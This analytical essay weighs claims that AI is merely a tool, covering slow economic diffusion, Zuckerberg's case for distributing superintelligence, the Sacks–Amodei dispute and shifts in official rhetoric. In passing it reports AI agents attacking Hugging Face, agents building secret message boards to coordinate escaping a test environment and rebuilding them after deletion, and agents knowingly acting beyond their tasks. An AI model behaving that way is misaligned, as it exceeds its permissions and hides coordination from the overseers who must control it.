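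That 2 percent growth rate already includes the gains from electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet. None of them permanently raised the American economy's growth rate, though growth might well have slowed without them. If AI's effect is similar to electricity's, it may only keep income growing at about the rate people are used to.

The economist Paul Krugman accepts electrification as a good example of a delayed payoff but thinks two other episodes deserve equal weight. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without radical new technologies, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early. If AI does bring a boom, it may not last either.

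Growth of 4.5 percent would be nearly twice the American average for 1947 to 2007. Andreessen imagined this tripling in early 2026 and compared the result to the decades around 1900. Growth at that rate would make people much richer within a generation, but few would call a 25 percent gain over five years the end of scarcity.

Growth of 30 percent a year has no precedent in a large economy. China's economy grew by around 10 percent a year for three decades, enough to increase output tenfold in 24 years, but it did so partly by adopting machines and methods that richer countries had already developed. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, one participant calculates that ten years of 20 percent growth would produce about ninety years' worth of ordinary progress, and adds that ninety years was enough to get from covered wagons to rockets.

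Some abundance claims don't require AI to transform the whole economy. One service can become almost free while the economy-wide average barely changes, as happened with long-distance calls and photographs. An AI tutor for every child, cheap first drafts of contracts and cheap readings of X-rays are all possible if AI is an ordinary technology, and some of this is already available.

Andreessen has suggested that $100 goods might sell for a penny, which would be a ten-thousandfold fall in prices in general. If prices fell in step with productivity, that would take about 209 years at 4.5 percent annual productivity growth, and about 35 years even at 30 percent.

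Cowen's sluggish half of the economy makes such claims even harder to defend. If a family spends half its income on things AI can make cheaper and half on things it can't, making the first half free would let the family buy twice as much as before. Further improvements in AI wouldn't raise that limit until they also lowered the cost of the other half.

Medicine needs a separate test because growth rates are a poor measure of cures. A drug that ended most cancer deaths might add little to output per hour and still be worth more than anything else AI produced. The obstacle is how long clinical trials take. A trial that starts in late 2026 and follows patients for five years can't finish before late 2031, nearly three years after the end of the presidential term in which the Townhall columnist wanted cancer cured. A cure within that term would require regulators to accept faster kinds of evidence,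 or AI to predict a drug's long-term effects well enough for doctors to trust the prediction. Both are possible, but society hasn't adopted medicines in either way so far.

### What firms are doing with AI

According to American surveys, AI is spreading quickly but not deeply. Allen (2026) compared three of them for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. In the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, about 18 percent of firms were using AI at the end of 2025, and about 22 percent were eight months later, on the same question. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, cites the later figure. The increase works out to about six percentage points a year, and if it continued at that rate, four firms in five would be using AI in about ten years. But adoption seldom follows a straight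 line, and the Census Bureau changed its method in late 2025, so the new figures don't continue the older series.

This measure can understate how many people use AI, because it counts a bakery with two employees the same as a retailer with thousands, and larger firms lead in adoption (Garcia Luna, 2026). It can also overstate how much AI matters, because a firm counts as a user whether its staff consult a chatbot once a fortnight or run the whole business on agents. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) also reports that most firms without AI say it doesn't apply to what they do.

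Other surveys show higher adoption. About 41 percent of respondents to the Real-Time Population Survey said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work, which suggests that many employees started using it before their employers did. More than 60 percent of service firms and about half of manufacturers in the New York region now use AI, up from 40 and 26 percent a year earlier, according to the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). But most of these firms invest modest sums, typically only a small share of their workers use AI, and few have laid anyone off because of it.

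People who expect rapid diffusion often cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that those were curious early users, and that the total had apparently only doubled a year later. They also distrust user counts that ignore what people do with the technology. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI, but those uses include typing up dictated notes. About 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

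Narayanan and Kapoor may expect AI to spread too slowly. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* (2026) reports national evidence that generative AI is spreading as fast as personal computers did in the 1980s, and computers spread faster than electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer was expensive and a chatbot is free to try, so the comparison overstates how fast AI is spreading. Their essay cites a study from August 2024 in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. That estimate of hours is now more than two years old and probably too low. This evidence doesn't suggest that AI must take forty years to transform the economy, or that it will do so in five.

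Programming illustrates the gap between using AI and producing more with it. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang examined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and data on the AI tools they used. Coding activity rose by up to 180 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), but the number of projects rose by only 50 percent, and releases, the finished versions users can install, by only 30 percent.

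The gap was wider for agents that write code alongside a programmer. IT Brew reports that these agents increased lines of code by 741 percent, but pull requests (proposed changes for colleagues to review) by only 65 percent and releases by 20 percent. The researchers blamed human bottlenecks. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and approve its release.

This strongly supports Cowen's argument, because programming should be an easy case. Programmers like new tools, the work is already digital, and most software needs no government approval. If so much of the gain is lost before a program is released, a hospital or a tax office will probably lose more. The study has limits, though. Developers who choose AI tools may differ from those who don't, and a release can be large or trivial. Teams may also need another year or two to reorganise around the extra code, just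 as factory owners gained little from electricity until they moved their machines.

### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

Optimists who expect abundance soon can reasonably reply that earlier technologies couldn't help people adopt them. A motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself, but a capable AI agent might read a company's records, learn how its staff work and adapt to them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the debate, traces this argument to the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. It also describes a model by Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies takeoff, in which automating some mental work speeds up automating the rest.

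AI research itself could start the process. Common Dreams reported that Alexandr Wang, in his 2026 warning about superintelligence, wrote that forthcoming models could automate AI research and greatly accelerate other fields, including biology and economics. If AI systems improved themselves fast enough, a technology that would otherwise take twenty years to develop might take one.

Automated research directly shortens the first of the four stages and helps with the second, but it does less for the other two. A better model doesn't shorten a patient's five-year follow-up, pass a law or persuade a union. Narayanan and Kapoor give this answer when they say that improving AI's design cannot overcome external obstacles. In an August 2026 essay listed in *At a glance*, they also concluded from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases can't show what the next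 generation of agents will do, and the pair concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

Their answer also assumes that new organisations won't replace the ones adopting AI. A bank may take ten years to rebuild itself around AI, but a new company could start with agents in most positions and take the bank's customers. Second Thoughts mentions Uber, which ignored taxi laws and grew quickly, and suggests that countries with few rules might move first. Such competition could shorten the fourth stage considerably in advertising, software or online retail. It would help less with power stations, surgery and housing, where a newcomer needs land, permits or a licence.

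So the delay could be much shorter than electricity's, at least in part of the economy. But an optimist who relies on this reply can no longer compare AI to electricity. People took time to find uses for looms, motors and cars, which gave governments time to write safety rules. A system that improves itself, installs itself and runs companies that outcompete human ones would be something new, and its makers couldn't cite the car as evidence that society will cope.

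### Slow benefits and fast harms

Slow diffusion gives some support to the tool claim. If AI takes thirty years to spread through the economy, most people will have time to change jobs, and regulators can learn from small failures before large ones occur. That is a real answer to fears of sudden mass unemployment, even if Huang is right that AGI has arrived. But slow diffusion would also mean that his customers must wait decades for most of the $100 trillion market he described.

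A technology that spreads slowly can still replace workers, as tractors replaced farm horses over decades. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar objection to Narayanan and Kapoor. It argues that "normal" is the wrong word for AI if it gradually becomes able to do most of what people do, however long the change takes.

Slow diffusion is a much weaker answer to misuse and misalignment, because AI can do harm without passing through all four stages. A hospital that wants to use AI has to test it, train staff, satisfy insurers and perhaps wait for a change in the law, while a thief needs only a working copy. OpenAI's agents were still being tested and had no customers when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call the attack a failure of control that better engineering would have prevented, but it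 is hard to reconcile with their view that the risks come from deployment and that control isn't particularly difficult.

Optimists can use slow diffusion to defend the claim that AI is just a tool only if they accept that abundance will come later, and even then the defence works better for jobs than for safety. Slow diffusion also weakens the argument for building AI quickly. Andreessen wrote in his manifesto that slowing AI development would cause deaths, and he called those deaths a form of murder. If hospitals will need twenty years to absorb the AI that already exists, a few months' delay in building the next model would cause far fewer deaths than he implied, and faster trials or better hospital software might save more lives than avoiding the delay.

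## Does giving superintelligence to everyone make it safe?

Some optimists now accept that AI will soon be enormously powerful. They expect it to be safe anyway if everybody has it, because then nobody can use it to dominate everyone else.

Mark Zuckerberg makes the fullest case for this view in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026). He expects people to be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years", and he thinks it will probably bring greater challenges than any in our lifetimes. He asks whether a few institutions will control it or it will be "a tool that empowers everyone".

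In that question, the alternative to a tool is something only a few institutions can use, so "tool" means AI that its user controls, however powerful it is. Such a tool is quite unlike Andreessen's toaster. Zuckerberg promises everyone a personal agent that works "24/7" on their health, career and finances, and such an agent has to choose many of its own actions.

AI can be a "tool" in this sense even if AGI is imminent, since a superintelligence could serve whoever uses it. But Zuckerberg argues that AI will be safe if companies and governments distribute it widely, so his case for safety now depends on the effects of distribution rather than on what AI is.

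### Zuckerberg's position in 2025 and 2026

Zuckerberg had used the word "tool" in a similar way a year earlier, but had contrasted it with mass replacement of people rather than with monopoly. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a Meta memo of 30 July 2025, he wrote that the company's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He thought the rest of the decade would probably decide whether superintelligence became "a tool for personal empowerment" or a force for replacing much of society.

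In the memo, Zuckerberg was also more cautious about open source. The maker of an open-source or "open-weight" AI model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might publish less, since in 2024 Zuckerberg had called open source necessary for a good AI future. But the memo was not a complete reversal, because he had also said that year that a big change in what AI could do might make publishing unsafe.

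In July 2026 Meta began an advertising campaign. In a video advertisement quoted in Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign*, the company complains of people who "will have you believe" AI will leave everyone behind. The advertisement ends with the slogan "The future is for everyone", which the August essay took as its title. Later in July, Zuckerberg wrote in a Wall Street Journal opinion article, quoted by Gazetteer SF, that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it". Putting the question this way leaves out the option of building superintelligence later, or not at all.

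By August, Zuckerberg had dropped most of his caution about open source. He now wrote that, when it comes to control of AI itself, the most dangerous scenario is one in which leading companies train powerful models and keep them for themselves. On the day the essay appeared, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model that can run on a personal computer. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg*, it would also publish the weights of a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. He still promised to release only "some" open models. Most people would use Meta's AI through free or paid services on the company's own computers, which Meta could switch off, unlike a model that people had already downloaded.

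### The argument from balance of power

Zuckerberg supports his case with three thought experiments. Someone with the only superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. Someone with the only superintelligent hacker could break into almost any computer system, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix the weaknesses first. A business with the only superintelligence would outcompete all the others, but if every business had one, the economy would be more dynamic than it is today.

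He generalizes from these cases that people and institutions with competing interests check one another, as they do in a democracy. He also argues that alignment can't replace these checks, because people disagree about what is good, and a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others', however well it was trained. This is a good argument against relying on one benevolent machine to solve the whole problem, but it doesn't show that a badly aligned machine becomes safe when many copies of it exist.

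His policies mostly follow from the principle. Meta will offer free versions to billions of people, auction extra computing power, and build a private mode in which even Meta can't see what a user's agent does. Its independent directors will approve the safety criteria for new models and check each release against them. He wants AI companies to give the government unfinished models, along with engineers, so it can repair critical systems before the public can use the models. He opposes fixed review periods because he thinks delaying American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk.

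The lawyer example works partly because a judge can throw out a bad argument from either side. There is no equivalent of a judge when one person releases a virus. The example also depends on the lawyers being equally good, but under Meta's auction a large company could buy far more computing power for its case than a tenant it was trying to evict.

Zuckerberg's argument about jobs has a similar gap. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Futurism, objected that "everyone" in the 2025 memo includes business owners, who will choose to automate other people's work if they can. Zuckerberg partly answers this in his 2026 essay. He writes that computing power will always be limited, so it will make more sense to use it for valuable inventions than for automating jobs that people already do. That limit supplies the scarcity that Andreessen's argument from comparative advantage needed.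 But Zuckerberg doesn't say how much employers would pay for the work left to people.

### Sacks and Amodei

David Sacks argued for distribution in one sentence a week after Zuckerberg's essay, during a quarrel with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The quarrel began when the investor Gavin Baker said on Sacks's podcast that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied that Amodei had said this. On 15 August, Amodei replied at length on X, where he seldom posts.

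In the post, Amodei rejected the "false choice" between concentrating AI in a few hands through regulation and distributing it widely. He thinks AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation, because models improve as their makers spend more on computing. He thinks publishing weights helps somewhat but mostly moves power to whoever owns the most chips. He compared good regulation to the courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice. He also noted that the California safety law Anthropic supported exempts smaller companies.

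Sacks answered two days later with nine points. According to Kahn, he wrote that Amodei thinks the most advanced AI is "too powerful to distribute", while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". According to the Chinese report *分散还是集中？* ("Disperse or concentrate?"; Gao, 2026), Sacks said that critics like him had never opposed all regulation. They object to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself because its interests are concentrated and the public's are scattered. He also expected models to wait in long queues for approval.

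Sacks was partly right about Amodei. Three weeks earlier, in a statement for Anthropic, Amodei had called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said the company had never sought to ban open models. But he does think some models could be too dangerous to distribute, since he wants every sufficiently capable model to pass mandatory safety tests and has argued that regulators should be able to block or withdraw one that fails, as they can with an aircraft.

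The aircraft example also shows that the choice is false. Many airlines fly planes from several manufacturers, so no single company controls air travel, but none may fly a type that regulators haven't certified. Kahn made the same point about San Francisco's more than 3,000 restaurants, which are all subject to food-safety rules. Sacks can fairly reply that rules sometimes protect large companies, but that is a reason to write them carefully, not evidence that untested models are safe.

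In that sentence, Sacks treats AI as too powerful to centralise, which nobody would say of an ordinary machine such as a loom. He and Amodei agree that AI is extraordinarily powerful but disagree about who should control it.

### Does distribution prevent monopoly?

If only one company or government had superintelligence, it might be able to outcompete every rival, win every lawsuit and watch every citizen. Everyone else's only protection would be its good intentions, and Zuckerberg is right that trusting absolute power has rarely turned out well for people. If many had superintelligence, a single bad owner would be much less dangerous.

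But giving everyone access may not achieve this. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decades that AI should be widely distributed, agreed with Zuckerberg's goal. But in a response described by Shimabukuro (2026), he objected that balancing power among a system's users does not balance power over the system itself. Even if all users have equal access, the owner still controls the system. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, supports open-source AI but told the Associated Press that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems designed by Meta.

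Open weights partly address this objection, because users who have downloaded a model don't depend on its maker's servers. They still need chips, and running the largest models for millions of people takes data centres that few organisations own. Oversight by Meta's directors also offers some protection, but Zuckerberg, the company's founder, acknowledges that Meta is a "founder-controlled company".

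In September, Sacks told Amodei and Altman that their companies have "a duopoly on frontier intelligence" by any reasonable measure, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduced. A year earlier he had counted five American companies competing vigorously at the frontier, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). If he was right both times, power became more concentrated in a year when the United States had no federal agency licensing AI models. That fits Amodei's view that concentration comes from the cost of computing power.

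### A toy calculation about misuse

Giving everyone a powerful system means giving it to careless and malicious people as well as careful ones. The risk of disaster depends on how many people have the system, how likely each is to cause a disaster, and how often defenders stop them.

Suppose a million people each hold a system that could cause a disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing one. Each person's chance of not causing one is 0.999999, so the chance that nobody does is 0.999999 to the power of one million, or about 37 percent. That leaves about a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster, even though almost everyone in the example is harmless.

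If defenders stop a share *d* of all attempts, and each of *n* holders has a chance *p* of trying, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ. The table keeps *p* at one in a million. It includes a billion holders because Zuckerberg wants to reach billions of people.

| Share of attempts that defenders stop | Chance of disaster, one million holders | Chance of disaster, one billion holders |
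|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1% | Almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 99.999% | 0.001% | 1% |

The calculation doesn't refute Zuckerberg, because good defence changes the result. But if a thousand times as many people have superintelligence, defenders have to cut the share of attempts that get through to a thousandth of what it was just to keep the risk the same.

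The calculation should also include the danger of concentrated control. Suppose one company holds the only system, and there is a 10 percent chance that its owners, or someone who seizes it, will use it to take permanent power. If that would be as bad as the pandemic, giving the system to a million people is safer as long as defenders stop more than about 90 percent of attempts. With a billion people, they have to stop about 99.99 percent. Someone who thought the chance of tyranny was 50 percent would accept a million holders even if defenders stopped only a third of attempts. All these numbers are invented, but they show how reasonable people can disagree about distribution because they disagree about the risk of tyranny.

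The number of holders could also be somewhere between one and a million. Twenty independent holders would prevent a monopoly, and if each had the same one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster through misuse, the total risk would be only 0.002 percent. Going from twenty holders to a million does much less to prevent monopoly than going from one to twenty, and it multiplies the expected number of disasters by 50,000. Zuckerberg would probably answer that twenty institutions could still dominate everybody else, since he wants a balance that favours individuals. That is a serious worry, but people have protections against twenty competing suppliers that they lack against one, such as being able to switch.

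### Can defence keep pace?

Zuckerberg expects defence to win because defenders will have more resources. He writes that the police and the army will be able to run the same models on more computers, and will sometimes have better models too. His plan therefore needs the government to have stronger AI than its citizens, so it wouldn't give everyone equal power. He also warns that such an imbalance could end in tyranny. He calls this a constant tension in democracy, which is fair, but a rule that everyone should have superintelligence doesn't determine how large the government's advantage should be.

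His argument is strongest for cybersecurity. When one person finds a flaw in a widely used program, its maker can send a fix to every user, so a single defender can protect millions of people. He notes that companies responding to incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face relied on open models to patch weaknesses. In the long run, he expects superintelligence to make most of the world's code verifiably secure.

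Until then, attackers may have the advantage for a while after each release. A thief can use a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may need months to update its old machines. For this reason, Zuckerberg wants the government to have models before they are finished. How much this helps depends on whether hospitals get the fixes before the model is released, and he opposes most delays that would ensure they do.

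Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks, because immune systems can't be updated the way software can. In July 2026, dozens of technology companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, asked the US government in an open letter to leave open models unrestricted, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei agreed with much of the letter but not with its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, whereas vaccinating a population takes years even when everything goes well.

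Anthropic sells closed models and Meta publishes open ones, so each company's position suits its business. Amodei at least proposes to find out who is right by testing the models before release.

Zuckerberg asks for humility about biological risk. People have been able to make harmful compounds for decades, he writes, and it has rarely become a significant problem. He would control dangerous physical materials instead of knowledge, speed up the approval of new treatments, and change strategy if "harmful examples emerge". Controlling materials is sensible, but it relies on restriction rather than distribution. Waiting for harmful examples is riskier. Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, objected in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that Zuckerberg never explains how he would handle a harm that society can't learn from by trial and error, such as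 an engineered pandemic. If an open model helped cause one, its maker couldn't withdraw the model afterwards.

The private mode also makes this harder. A company that can see how people use its model can spot somebody who keeps asking about viruses and close the account. If Meta can't see this, it has to rely on the model's refusals, yet Zuckerberg also wants AI companies to help the police identify people who misuse their systems. People have good reasons to want privacy from a company that knows so much about their health and finances, but he doesn't discuss how that privacy would make misuse harder to detect.

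### What if the systems themselves go wrong?

All of this assumes that the systems obey whoever holds them. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety campaign group, asked why Meta thinks anyone could control "something exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". The Associated Press reporters Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Zuckerberg's essay came days after news that a Meta model had hacked another company. Aguirre wants governments to arrange a pause and steer development towards "controllable AI tools". For him too, a tool is something people control, but he doesn't think Meta's superintelligence would be one.

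The timing of the breach embarrassed Meta, and the breach shows that Meta can't yet count on its own models to stay within bounds. But one breach doesn't refute Zuckerberg or show that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable. He could answer that nobody needs to control every system perfectly if other systems can stop the ones that misbehave.

Whether other systems would help depends on whether they fail in the same way. Suppose five companies each build a model, and each model has a 10 percent chance of a hidden flaw that makes it act against its users. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all five models have one is 1 in 100,000, so there would almost certainly be at least one sound model to oppose the faulty ones. If the flaw comes from a training method that all five companies use, the chance could be close to 10 percent. Handing out more copies of a model doesn't help, because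 they would all have the same flaw and could all fail at the same time.

Zuckerberg hopes that several companies will build models with different values that can check each other. But he also wants to protect distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers. Distillation helps competition by letting smaller companies catch up, but a model trained this way might also learn the other model's faults, which would make the two more alike.

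Having many agents doesn't guarantee that they will oppose one another either. Platformer reported that OpenAI's agents set up secret message boards to coordinate hacking their way out of a test environment, and recreated the boards after OpenAI deleted them. Because those agents all came from one company, the episode is weak evidence about what rival companies' agents would do, but it is better evidence against relying on similar agents to police one another.

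Zuckerberg also argues that widespread use would prove that alignment had succeeded. By alignment he means that an agent shares its user's goals, within legal and safety limits. He reasons that people won't trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it works against them, so if billions of people use and scrutinise these agents, their makers must have solved the problem. The first step is plausible, but the second doesn't follow. People can judge whether an agent books the right flight, though they see very little of how it would behave if it had an unusual opportunity or a chance to avoid being shut down. ChatGPT was already very popular when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

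Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, seemed less confident that adoption would settle whether superintelligence is safe. In September he wrote that alignment "can be the gating factor for scaling" as Meta approaches the frontier, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. If Meta may have to solve alignment before it builds larger models, it can't rely on the public to check them later.

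Zuckerberg himself raises the hardest case for his theory, an AI system that improves itself. He writes that such a system is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals", so it would not be a tool even in his sense. He imagines it getting 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of electricity. At that rate, a system with slightly more than 1 percent of the world's computing power would produce more intelligence than everyone else combined.

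He thinks any company that refuses to let its AI do this will fall behind. He proposes that companies build so much computing capacity that they can use enough of it for self-improvement to remain competitive and still devote a large majority to people's own goals. But the self-improving system could still have most of the intelligence. If it ran on 10 percent of the computers and people's agents ran on the other 90 percent, it would have about eleven times as much effective intelligence as the agents, unless they received the same improvements. Companies might pass the improvements on quickly, since innovations in AI tend to spread within months. People would have to rely on those companies to do so, and to notice in time if the system's goals had become dangerous.

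## How did the balance between the claims move from 2023 to 2026?

The US government and its advisers moved through three arguments in roughly this order. They first answered warnings about AI by saying that it was only a machine, then said that AGI was not close, and finally accepted that AI would be extremely powerful but argued that everyone should have it and that America had to win the race against China. This sequence fits the industry much less well, because people there used all three arguments throughout, and some of the most important figures never followed it.

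### What 14 texts show

Héctor Pérez-Urbina's *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) is the most systematic attempt to measure how AI leaders' language has changed. Pérez-Urbina uses "techno-supremacy" to mean excessive trust in technology as the best way to solve complicated social problems. He listed 19 people with power over the funding and development of AI, then kept the seven who had written most about AI and society. They were Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Marc Andreessen, the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI. He chose two texts by each, dating from September 2017 to February 2025.

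Pérez-Urbina labels each sentence that expresses this trust in technology, contradicts it or responds to a worry about AI. A promise that technology will bring prosperity to all mankind gets two labels, one for predicting a utopian future and one for treating technology as the driver of progress. He gives double weight to the labels he considers most important and adjusts the totals for text length.

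He then calculates two scores, adherence and balance. Adherence is the total for techno-supremacy minus the total against it. Balance is the smaller total divided by the sum of both, so it runs from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an evenly divided one. In his worked example, a text has 10 points for and 5 against, so its adherence is 5 and its balance is 0.33.

Five of the seven authors adhered more strongly to techno-supremacy in their later text than in their earlier one, and four of those five also became more one-sided. Pichai's *Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI* (2020) leaned slightly against techno-supremacy, while his 2025 essay on "a golden age of innovation" leaned strongly towards it. Suleyman moved the other way. The most extreme texts in both directions date from late 2023 onwards. Andreessen's manifesto and Altman's *The Intelligence Age* are among the most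 enthusiastic, and Amodei's remarks at the first AI Safety Summit are the most critical. Pérez-Urbina describes this as polarisation after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

The sample is too small to support much of a before-and-after comparison. Ten of the 14 texts appeared after ChatGPT's launch, so the highest and lowest scores would probably fall among those ten even if nothing had changed. Only Pichai and Khosla have one text from each period. Pérez-Urbina also reports that four of the five texts that most often dismiss worries came after the launch, but chance alone would put three or four of them there.

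The occasion can also affect a score. Amodei's score rose between a speech about his company's safety policy and an essay about what AI could do for medicine and poverty, so the rise is hardly evidence that he stopped worrying. Pérez-Urbina himself warns that an author may adapt to an audience without changing their convictions.

He is the paper's only author and reports no second coder, so another reader might have labelled the same sentences differently. For example, he writes that Andreessen's manifesto acknowledges no concerns, although Andreessen concedes in it that machines already make decisions for people. Readers could also mistake the score for a measure of complacency. Someone who proposes a technical fix for a danger gets double points for techno-supremacy, so a person who wants a better off switch would score higher than one who wants a ban.

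Pérez-Urbina left out social media posts and most speech, including podcasts, because they are harder to analyse. This excludes much of the argument about whether AI is just a tool. Huang and Zuckerberg were on his list of 19 but have no text in the sample, and Sacks was not on the list. His scores also don't separate the tool claim from the imminence claim. Andreessen's two 2023 texts and Altman's 2024 essay all score as strongly enthusiastic, though only Altman predicted superintelligence. The study therefore gives weak evidence that some executives became more enthusiastic, and no evidence about which argument they used to answer warnings.

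### 2023 and 2024: only a machine

In 2023 Andreessen made the best-known optimistic case. He argued that AI is code with no wants of its own, and that it resembles earlier machines that people feared and then got used to. He promised abundance but gave no date for human-level AI.

He was arguing against the official view. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Governments were still talking this way in May 2024, when 16 AI companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, though Pérez-Urbina notes that the agenda by then included innovation as well as safety.

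The industry was less united behind Andreessen than it may have looked. Pérez-Urbina points out that 18 of his 19 leaders did not sign the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he takes this as a sign that they disagreed with the emphasis on safety. But a leader could oppose the pause and still think the danger was real. Altman, who didn't sign that letter, signed the statement about extinction two months later.

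Promises about AI grew more ambitious during 2024. Altman wrote in September that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away, and Amodei published his essay on AI's radical benefits in October. Neither reassured readers that AI is just a tool. The most prominent predictions of very powerful AI therefore came from people who also warned about it. The most prominent optimist who called AI harmless made no such prediction.

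### Early 2025: the government changes sides

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and soon replaced Biden's order with one about "removing barriers to American leadership in AI". He also backed an OpenAI-led plan to invest $500 billion. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February, Vice President J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He compared AI to the steam engine and said it would never replace human beings.

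Vance used two of Andreessen's arguments, that AI resembles earlier technologies and that it augments people. He promised growth and better jobs, not superintelligence. Investors had used the tool claim to oppose government policy in 2023, but now the vice president was making it, and it had nearly become government policy.

The race with other countries was already part of the argument when the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. The plan opened by describing a competition for global dominance, and it promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. It also called for research on how to understand and control advanced models, and for government tests of the national security risks they pose. The plan was therefore more cautious than Vance's speech, since that research would be unnecessary if AI were a tool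 like the steam engine.

Sacks was also more careful at this time than his later slogans suggest. On the *All-In* podcast in May 2025, he discussed Amodei's warning about white-collar jobs and called mass job loss and a superintelligence beyond human control "legitimate things to worry about". But he complained that people had exaggerated these worries far beyond the evidence, and he suspected an agenda. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article that strongly takes his side, reports the remarks. Sacks treated the danger as legitimate but unproven, a view that new evidence could change, whereas Andreessen's toaster comparison rules the danger out whatever the evidence.

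### August 2025: "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and it disappointed many people who had expected a leap. Two days later Sacks, then Trump's AI and crypto czar, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The blog post *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025) has the full text.

Sacks saw the opposite of the rapid takeoff that, in his account, doomers had predicted. In that scenario, the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and soon become a "godlike superintelligence". He said instead that the leading models had similar scores on standard tests and that companies kept overtaking one another with each new release, which he thought should be impossible during a takeoff. He also saw the models becoming more specialised, with different strengths in coding, mathematics and personality, instead of one model becoming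 best at everything.

These observations show how close the companies are to each other, but very little about how fast they are all advancing. Five companies' test scores could cluster, and the companies could leapfrog each other as Sacks described, whether they were all two years or fifty years from AGI. Clustering therefore can't help anyone choose between the two forecasts.

The leapfrogging was good evidence that no company had begun a runaway takeoff by August 2025, but it could not show that none would begin one in 2027. Specialisation is even weaker evidence, because coding and mathematics are among the most important skills for AI research. A model that became unusually good at them would bring automated AI research closer.

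Sacks's evidence was relevant to the outcome he feared most, an alliance of corporate and state power that used AI for censorship, because several strong competitors make that harder. He quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power between "various human/AI fusions" instead of one dominant AGI. Zuckerberg made a similar case a year later, so the argument for spreading AI was already present when Sacks was calling AGI overhyped.

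He also argued that people and AI were dividing the work between them. He wrote that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objective function, the measure of success that a system tries to maximise. People had to supply context, write detailed prompts, check the results and repeat the process. Srinivasan called this "middle-to-middle" rather than end to end, because a person does the first and last parts of the job. Sacks concluded that predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

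Here Sacks based the tool claim mainly on AI's limited ability. That was consistent, because he was denying that AGI was imminent, but it made the claim depend on the state of the technology in August 2025. METR found that by July 2026 OpenAI's agents were knowingly acting outside their assigned tasks. This falls short of rewriting their own objective functions, but the difference would do little to reassure people who worry about AI acting on its own.

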